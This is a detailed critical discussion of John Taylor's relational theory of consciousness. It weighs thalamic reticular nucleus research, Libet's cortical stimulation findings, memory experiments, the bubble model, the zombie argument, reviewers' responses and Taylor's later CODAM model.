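Later research on rodents mostly counts against the idea that NRT cells form a sheet of strongly connected, mutually inhibitory cells. In mice more than two weeks old, light that made almost all NRT cells fire produced detectable inhibition in only one of 49 NRT cells. Cho, Huguenard and Paz (2025), in *A Dual Inhibitory Network in the Thalamic Reticular Nucleus*, found that some NRT cells in mice inhibit others, but these connections were sparse and local. Every NRT cell they recorded also received inhibition from the external globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia. They suggest this more diffuse inhibition may support global control, so the basal ganglia, which Taylor treated as a minor candidate, now look more promising.

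Electrical connections between NRT cells are much more common than chemical ones, the kind that can inhibit. *A Mixed Electrical and Chemical Synapse in the Thalamic Reticular Nucleus* (2024) describes electrical connections in rats as abundant, especially between close neighbours, and chemical ones as sparse. In hundreds of paired recordings, the researchers found one pair of cells with both kinds. This fits poorly with negative diffusion, because current through an electrical connection flows from the more excited cell to the less excited one. That tends to even out differences, as ordinary diffusion does.

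These results don't settle the matter for humans. Taylor says that cats and primates have dendrite-to-dendrite connections in the NRT but rats don't, so he might have expected rodents to differ. However, researchers had reported such connections in rats by 1997, two years before his book came out, and nobody knows what they do. Their effects could also be too small to detect from the cell body, where researchers usually record. Modellers also still use mutual inhibition. *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles* describes a detailed model that includes it alongside electrical connections.

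The NRT could still support competition even if its cells hardly inhibit one another. Activity in one part of the thalamus can excite NRT cells that then inhibit another part. Crabtree and Isaac found such pathways in rodents, according to *Selective activation of central thalamic fiber pathway facilitates behavioral performance*. Taylor could replace negative diffusion with a circuit like this and keep the rest of his theory, but he would have to show that it can produce a winner across the whole cortex.

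Some of Taylor's evidence for competition doesn't depend on the NRT. The psychologist Alan Baddeley asked people to repeat strings of five digits and questioned them at random moments about their thoughts. People who were aware of the digits reported unrelated thoughts less than 10 per cent of the time, while those who repeated the digits automatically reported unrelated thoughts just over half the time. Taylor explains this as competition between one buffer for digits and another for words. The result suggests that conscious contents exclude one another, but a limited supply of attention could also explain it.

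### Libet's patients

Taylor's most precise evidence comes from experiments that Libet and his colleagues began in the 1960s. They carried out 99 tests in 92 patients who were awake during brain surgery for movement disorders, mostly Parkinson's disease. They placed an electrode on the touch area of the cortex and applied pulses of current, usually about 60 per second. With enough current, patients felt a light touch or tingling, typically on the opposite hand.

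Patients felt nothing below a certain current, however long the pulses went on. At this threshold current, the pulses had to continue for half a second to one second before patients felt anything. Stronger currents produced a sensation sooner. Libet found that the threshold current was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the pulse frequency, so about half the current was enough at four times the frequency.

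Taylor noticed that this relation has a simple physical meaning. If the length of each pulse and the resistance stay the same, electrical power is proportional to the square of the current times the frequency. Halving the current divides its square by four, and multiplying the frequency by four cancels this out, so the power at threshold is always about the same. He proposes two laws on page 163:

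- To start a sensation at a fixed frequency, the electrode must deliver a critical amount of energy.
- To keep the sensation going, it must deliver a critical amount of power.

Energy is power multiplied by time, so under the energy law a pulse train half as long needs about 1.4 times the current. The law can't hold for long trains, because it implies that even a very weak current would eventually produce a sensation, and Libet found that such a current never did. For trains longer than about a second, the threshold depends on power alone.

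Taylor explains the delay as a competition. The patient is already conscious of something, such as the sight of the operating room. The current keeps cells active for long enough to create an artificial buffer working memory, and the activity in it has to displace what the patient is already conscious of. Taylor and Alavi simulated this with 400 model neurons representing the cortex, NRT and thalamus. They gave the network one input, added a second, and measured how long the second took to suppress the first. A stronger second input took less time, and the curve of time against strength looked similar to Libet's.

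A much simpler system would also produce this kind of curve. One example is a single unit that adds up its input, constantly leaks some of the total and responds when the total reaches a threshold *θ*. If the input has constant strength *s* and the leak has a time constant *τ*, the unit responds after a time *T* given by *sτ*(1 − e^(−*T*/*τ*)) = *θ*. For short times this is close to *sT* = *θ*, so the total input has to reach a fixed amount. For long times it approaches *sτ* = *θ*, so the input only has to be strong enough for the total to reach the threshold despite the leak. If *s* is electrical power, these are Taylor's two laws, yet the unit has no NRT, no competitors and no memory beyond its running total. Taylor uses leaky units like this in his model of the phonological store.

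The square-root relation is more informative than the shape of the curve. A unit that added up electric charge would need only a quarter of the current at four times the frequency, which isn't what Libet found. Any accumulator that fits Libet's data has to respond to something like the square of the current. The simulation in chapter 8 doesn't test this, because Taylor and Alavi varied the strength of the new input, not the frequency of the pulses. Taylor says a mathematical analysis explains both laws, but he leaves it out of the book.

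A better test would vary what the patient is already conscious of. If the new sensation has to displace the old one, patients should need longer stimulation, or a stronger current, when they are absorbed in something vivid. A simple accumulator gives no reason to expect this. Libet's work is good evidence that this kind of stimulation has to last a while before people feel anything, but it doesn't specifically support competition. Taylor concedes on page 169 that nobody had yet tried to explain the data by competition within the cortex.

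### Does the memory evidence support the thesis?

Competition is supposed to explain which activity becomes conscious. Taylor bases his case for the role of memory mostly on experiments in which past experience affects people without their realising it. In the "false fame" experiments, the psychologist Larry Jacoby and his colleagues had people read a list of non-famous names. Later they mixed these names with new ones, some of them famous, and asked which were famous. Participants were more likely to call a name famous if they had read it before, especially if they were doing another task at the same time and so couldn't consciously recall the list.

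This is good evidence that memory influences judgement, but not that being conscious of a name *consists in* its relation to memory. People mistook the familiarity of the old names for fame. They would presumably have been just as conscious of a name they had never seen.

Another experiment bears more directly on experience. People judged that words they had recently read stayed on a screen longer than new words, although both were shown for the same length of time. If the words really seemed to last longer, memory had altered the experience and not only a later judgement. That would show that memory affects what people experience, but it wouldn't explain why they experience anything at all.

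Taylor also describes a woman who had nearly killed herself while wearing a certain perfume. Six months later, apparently recovered, she put it on to use it up, and the next thing she knew, she was in hospital having her stomach pumped. He tells this story to show that emotional memories can have powerful effects without being conscious. But it is an odd example for a theory of consciousness, since the memory seems to have affected her actions without giving her any conscious experience to report.

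To support the stronger thesis, Taylor would need evidence that people lose consciousness of something when they lose the relevant memories. Amnesia provides a partial test. Patients without a hippocampus still perceive normally, so perception can't need new episodic memories from net E. But they keep many older memories, so their amnesia doesn't show whether perception needs E at all. Taylor can accept that these patients perceive normally, since he bases passive consciousness on other kinds of memory. In chapter 12 he says that episodic memories feed into the competition between buffers, but they could influence which buffer wins without being necessary for one to win.

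Semantic memory doesn't seem to be necessary for all perception either. Taylor mentions people who lose the meanings of words after damage to Wernicke's area, in the temporal lobe, but they can still hear speech. The remaining kind is preprocessing memory, such as the learned connections that detect edges or colours. Removing all these connections would also remove most of vision, so an experimenter couldn't tell whether the person had stopped seeing because they lacked a relation to the past or because they had lost the machinery for processing what they see.

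The "palm" example is a bigger problem for the thesis. In Taylor's model, semantic memory relates the word to both its meanings before the person is aware of either. The losing meaning is connected to past experience just as the winning one is, yet it stays unconscious. So a relation to memory can't explain why one meaning becomes conscious and the other doesn't. In the model, that depends on which meaning wins in a buffer where activity lasts, and on page 134 Taylor admits that he can't yet justify identifying the winner with passive consciousness.

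## Does the theory explain experience? Taylor's answer and the reviewers'

Even if Taylor is right about which pattern of activity wins, he still has to explain why winning should feel like anything. He begins with the point that a relation between brain activities isn't itself brain activity, which he thinks explains why the mind seems insubstantial (pages 122 and 123). That impression tempts people to treat mind and body as separate substances, as Descartes did.

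Taylor compares the way an input evokes memories to a skater who walks clumsily to the rink and then glides across the ice. At first, brain activity closely follows the signals from the senses. Once the input has evoked related memories, the activity depends much less on it, and Taylor suggests that this partial freedom is the source of the odd features of raw feels. He imagines a reader objecting that this freer activity is still just brain activity. He agrees, since "that is all there can be in the brain", and asks the reader to wait for an account of what makes it special.

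The argument shows how a theory can refer to something other than neurons without becoming dualist, but it shows little more. One stone can be heavier than another, and the relation "heavier than" isn't a stone, but nobody thinks this gives stones anything like a mind.

Broderick also suspected a "stealth externalism" in the theory, because Taylor wants consciousness to depend on the brain alone, but memories are traces of past contact with the outside world. Suppose someone made an exact copy of an adult's brain a moment ago. The copy would have all the original's connections but no past. If experience depends on relations to actual past events, the copy lacks the relations it needs. If experience depends only on the connections, the copy should have the same experiences as the original. Taylor seems to mean the connections, because he says they encode the relations. But connections are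 ordinary physical things, so the argument from insubstantiality is then much weaker.

### Bubbles of activity

By chapter 14, Taylor relies mainly on what he calls bubbles. A bubble is a patch of cortical activity that keeps itself going after a brief input has started it. He takes the idea from the scientist Shun-Ichi Amari, who described it mathematically in 1977. Each active cell excites its near neighbours, which keeps the patch active, and inhibits cells further away, which stops the patch from spreading.

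A simple case shows why a bubble can be stable. Take a single row of cells, and let *w*(*x*) be the strength of the connection between two cells a distance *x* apart, positive when they are close and negative when they are further apart. Suppose a cell needs a total input of *θ* to stay active. A cell at the edge of an active patch of width *a* receives

*W*(*a*) = ∫₀ᵃ *w*(*x*) d*x*.

The patch can sustain itself if *W*(*a*) = *θ*, because the cells at its edges then get just enough input. It is stable if *w*(*a*) is negative. A patch that becomes slightly too wide then shrinks back because its edge cells get too little input, and one that becomes slightly too narrow grows back because they get more than enough. The equation includes no outside input, so the patch can outlast whatever started it.

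In the simulation on page 278, a small input produces a full-sized bubble in about 300 milliseconds. In Amari's original model, a bubble lasted until a new input disturbed it. Taylor thinks real cells gradually respond less, so that the bubble fades.

Taylor expects bubbles to last longest where the upper layers of the cortex have the most cells, since those cells can excite one another most. These areas include the sites of the buffer working memories. In one study of four people, the trace of a sound lasted 1.5 to 3 seconds in the primary auditory cortex and 3.5 to 5 seconds in the secondary auditory cortex, which is higher in the processing hierarchy. Activity in the frontal lobes can last even longer, but Taylor rules out these lobes as the source of raw feels because people who lose much of their frontal cortex still have raw feels.

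Binocular rivalry provides better evidence about location. When each eye is shown a different picture, people see one and then the other, switching every few seconds, although the pictures stay the same. In monkeys, most cells in the early visual areas kept responding to their preferred picture even when the animal was seeing the other one. In 1997, David Sheinberg and Nikos Logothetis reported that in some higher areas, most cells fired significantly more when the animal saw their preferred picture. This fits Taylor's view that the brain first codes every interpretation and that experience begins only where one of them wins, but it doesn't show that the winning cells form bubbles.

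Another of his examples fits his model less well. After someone stares at a waterfall for about 30 seconds, the rock beside it appears to drift upwards. In a brain-scanning study of this kind of illusion, activity in the motion area MT faded over about nine seconds, as the illusion did, while activity in another region lasted about three seconds longer. Taylor counts long-lasting activity in an area above MT as support for his model (page 286). But the activity that faded with the illusion was in MT, which he treats as a stage before consciousness.

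### Matching bubbles to raw feels

Taylor then compares the features of bubbles with those of raw feels. He takes much of his list of features from the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. He leaves out the sense that an experience belongs to someone, because he thinks that requires a self.

| Raw feels | Bubbles in buffer working memory |
|---|---|
| They last for a time | Bubbles sustain themselves |
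| They take time to begin | A bubble takes time to form and win |
| One gives way smoothly to the next | A new winner quickly replaces the old one |
| People seem to look straight through them at the world | Buffers pass activity to one another easily |
| They come with their meaning settled | Bubbles form only at the highest level of coding |
| People can't tell how they arose | Processing leads one way into the bubble |
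| They seem intrinsic, or complete in themselves | Bubbles send little feedback to lower levels |
| Only one experience occurs at a time | Only one bubble wins |
| The features of an object belong together | Activity in different codes is correlated |

Taylor has the most evidence for the matches in timing. This evidence includes the delay before Libet's patients felt anything. Libet also told Taylor privately that the change to the new sensation took less than a tenth of that time. The psychologist Ernst Pöppel found that people in many cultures divide their actions into units of about three seconds, and that lines of verse usually take about as long to speak. Taylor connects this three-second span with how long activity lasts in the buffers.

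Taylor also presented the model in a 1998 paper, *Cortical activity and the explanatory gap*. One published comment on it, *The developmental gap in phenomenal experience*, credits the model with helping to explain the timing and unity of experience, but faults Taylor for not satisfactorily explaining how local networks relate to global ones. The omission is serious because a bubble is local and the theory needs a single winner across the cortex.

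Intrinsicness is the hardest feature for Taylor to match. If raw feels have no relations to anything else, he admits on page 273, his relational approach appears to be "completely stymied". He answers that the relations exist but are hidden from the person, because activity reaches the buffer by a route that the person can't retrace. The result therefore seems simple and complete in itself. This solution is ingenious, but it requires signalling to run mostly one way, and Taylor himself had objected to Edelman's theory on the ground that two-way signalling is nearly everywhere in the brain. He accepts that higher areas send signals back to lower ones when people imagine things, but says these signals only fill in details.

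Hidden processing also isn't enough to produce a raw feel. A pocket calculator displays an answer without showing the steps that led to it, but nobody thinks the answer feels like anything to the calculator. And lasting activity isn't the same as an experience of something lasting. A camera flash looks brief even if it leaves activity in the brain for another second.

Taylor writes on page 337 that raw feels aren't really intrinsic or atomic but come close enough to seem so. For these two features, then, he is explaining why people *think* experience has them. Dennett, who denies that qualia exist, could accept much of that explanation. But Taylor insists that raw feels are real, so he also has to show why bubbles produce them and not just the belief in them.

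### Zombies and the brain in the laboratory

Chalmers argues that no account of this kind could be enough to explain experience. He imagines a zombie that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. In the strongest version, its brain also matches the person's cell for cell. Chalmers finds no contradiction in this and concludes that such a being is logically possible. If it is, the physical facts about a brain don't guarantee experience, so experience must be something further. Taylor says on page 50 that if the argument works, it completely destroys his model and every other model that claims to solve the hard problem with the brain alone.

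He replies with a thought experiment (pages 51 and 52). A laboratory with unlimited money assembles brain cells into modules and connects them until it has something like a human brain. It adds sensors and a way to move around, and supplies nutrients so that the connections can keep growing. Taylor asks what principle could prevent this brain from eventually having experience, and says that nobody has discovered or thought of one. He adds that human development has amounted to billions of similar experiments, and that nobody has ever reported a zombie being born or growing up.

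The lack of reports is not evidence, because a zombie would sincerely say that it was conscious. The question about the laboratory brain is better, but Chalmers can agree with Taylor about the outcome. Broderick points out that the strongest defenders of the zombie argument admit that there are probably no zombies and that anything that functions like a conscious being is probably conscious. Chalmers thinks experience is a fundamental ingredient of the world, so he could say that a further law of nature connects it with brains. Taylor treats zombies as something observation could rule out, but the argument is about whether the physical facts logically guarantee experience.

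Taylor could have argued that being able to imagine something doesn't show that it is possible. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, but such water is impossible. Perhaps zombies seem possible only because people don't yet understand how brains and experience are connected. If so, Chalmers's conclusion wouldn't follow, but Taylor would still have to explain the connection.

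### Which conditions, and why those?

Broderick thinks Taylor answers a different question from the one Chalmers asked. Taylor looks for the sufficient conditions for consciousness, the features that brain activity has when it becomes conscious. The hard problem is closer to asking *why* those conditions are sufficient. Broderick allows that evolution might explain why brains have the relevant structures, since their functions could help an animal survive. But he finds no reason why a description in terms of experience should also apply to those structures. He doesn't rule out that science could provide one, but thinks the tools aren't available yet.

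Taylor does have a reply. Chalmers maintains that physical facts could entail consciousness only if there were an analysis of consciousness that they could satisfy, and he thinks there is none. Taylor's list of matching features is, in effect, an attempt at one. If having a raw feel were nothing more than having a lasting, unified state of hidden origin that comes with its meaning settled, then a brain with the right bubbles would have raw feels, and there would be no more need to explain why than to explain why unmarried men are bachelors. Taylor also gives the bubbles a function, which is to hold an input long enough for the brain to settle on the best interpretation.

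But the list leaves out the feeling itself. A system could hold its inputs, settle on an interpretation and be unable to report how it did so, and we could still sensibly ask whether it felt anything. Taylor says on page 336 that the process "entails consciousness", but on page 291 he wrote that the other side of the explanatory gap was "still far from clear". His argument supports only the more cautious statement, so Broderick's objection stands.

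Chalmers's *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* lists the NRT among many proposed correlates, citing Taylor and Alavi. That is reasonable, although in the book Taylor places experience in the buffers, not the NRT. Taylor even concludes on page 299 that dreaming doesn't need the NRT, because its cells can't transmit information normally during sleep.

The theory is more helpful on why one creature's experience differs from another's. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that science can't capture what it is like to be a bat, because an objective theory leaves out the bat's point of view. Taylor replies (pages 328 to 332) that a bat's concepts come from what it does in response to echoes, such as avoiding obstacles or hunting. Researchers could work out these actions from its brain activity and then try to imagine the experience. If bats remember their own pasts,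 those memories would make each bat's point of view even more private. This is a plausible account of what shapes a bat's experience, but it assumes that bats have experiences.

### How reviewers received the book

Broderick liked much of the book despite his main objection. He found the theory bold and detailed as an account of the sufficient conditions for consciousness, and as a non-scientist he gave it a fair chance of being correct. He also liked its "poetic idea" that consciousness fuses memory with perception, though he suspected that the idea's beauty had influenced Taylor as well as its explanatory power. He praised the book's attention to history, including the development of brain imaging and the clinical research of the 1960s and 1970s, and noted that Taylor never got carried away by recent results. He expected some readers to find the book difficult and others to find it superficial.

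The philosopher Nigel Thomas was much less impressed. In his review for Mind (2001), he wrote that the book had two aims, to survey the field and to persuade readers that relational consciousness should be the favourite to win, and that neither was "very well realized". His verdict shouldn't be taken as support for Chalmers. In the abstract of his 1998 article *Zombie Killer*, as PhilPeople gives it, Thomas complains that philosophers haven't sufficiently examined what the idea of a zombie entails.

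Reviewers in the general press were kinder. Publishers Weekly (July 1999) called the book sophisticated and said it avoided obscure jargon, but warned that it was "sometimes hard going for the lay reader". The reviewer also reported that Taylor thought his theory could be proved empirically and mathematically. This overstates Taylor's case, since he offers only a mathematical framework and a list of tests that could refute the theory. Christopher Bullock, in the Boston Book Review, expressed "an enthusiasm almost equal to Taylor's own" for the book's wealth of information and the way Taylor advances theorising in the field. The quotation comes from an excerpt booksellers use to promote the book, so it may not represent his whole review.

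### Taylor's later model

Taylor later developed a model called CODAM ("corollary discharge of attention movement"). A corollary discharge, or efference copy, is a copy the brain keeps of a command it sends. A copy of a command to move the eyes, for example, can help the brain allow for the resulting shift in the image. Taylor proposed that the brain also copies the signal that moves *attention*. According to *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (2021), he identified consciousness with this copy during the brief time it stays in a buffer, before the attended input arrives there and cancels it.

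Taylor thus kept the idea that consciousness depends on activity held briefly in a working memory buffer, but he changed what the buffer holds. In 1999 it held the winning interpretation of the input, enriched by memories, whereas in CODAM it holds a copy of a control signal. The crucial relation is now between that signal and the input about to arrive, so stored past experience is no longer central. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* objects that the qualities of the experience then seem to belong to the copy and not to the sensory signal. If someone attends to a red patch, the redness should come from the signal about the patch, but on this model the person is conscious while the buffer holds only the command to attend to it.
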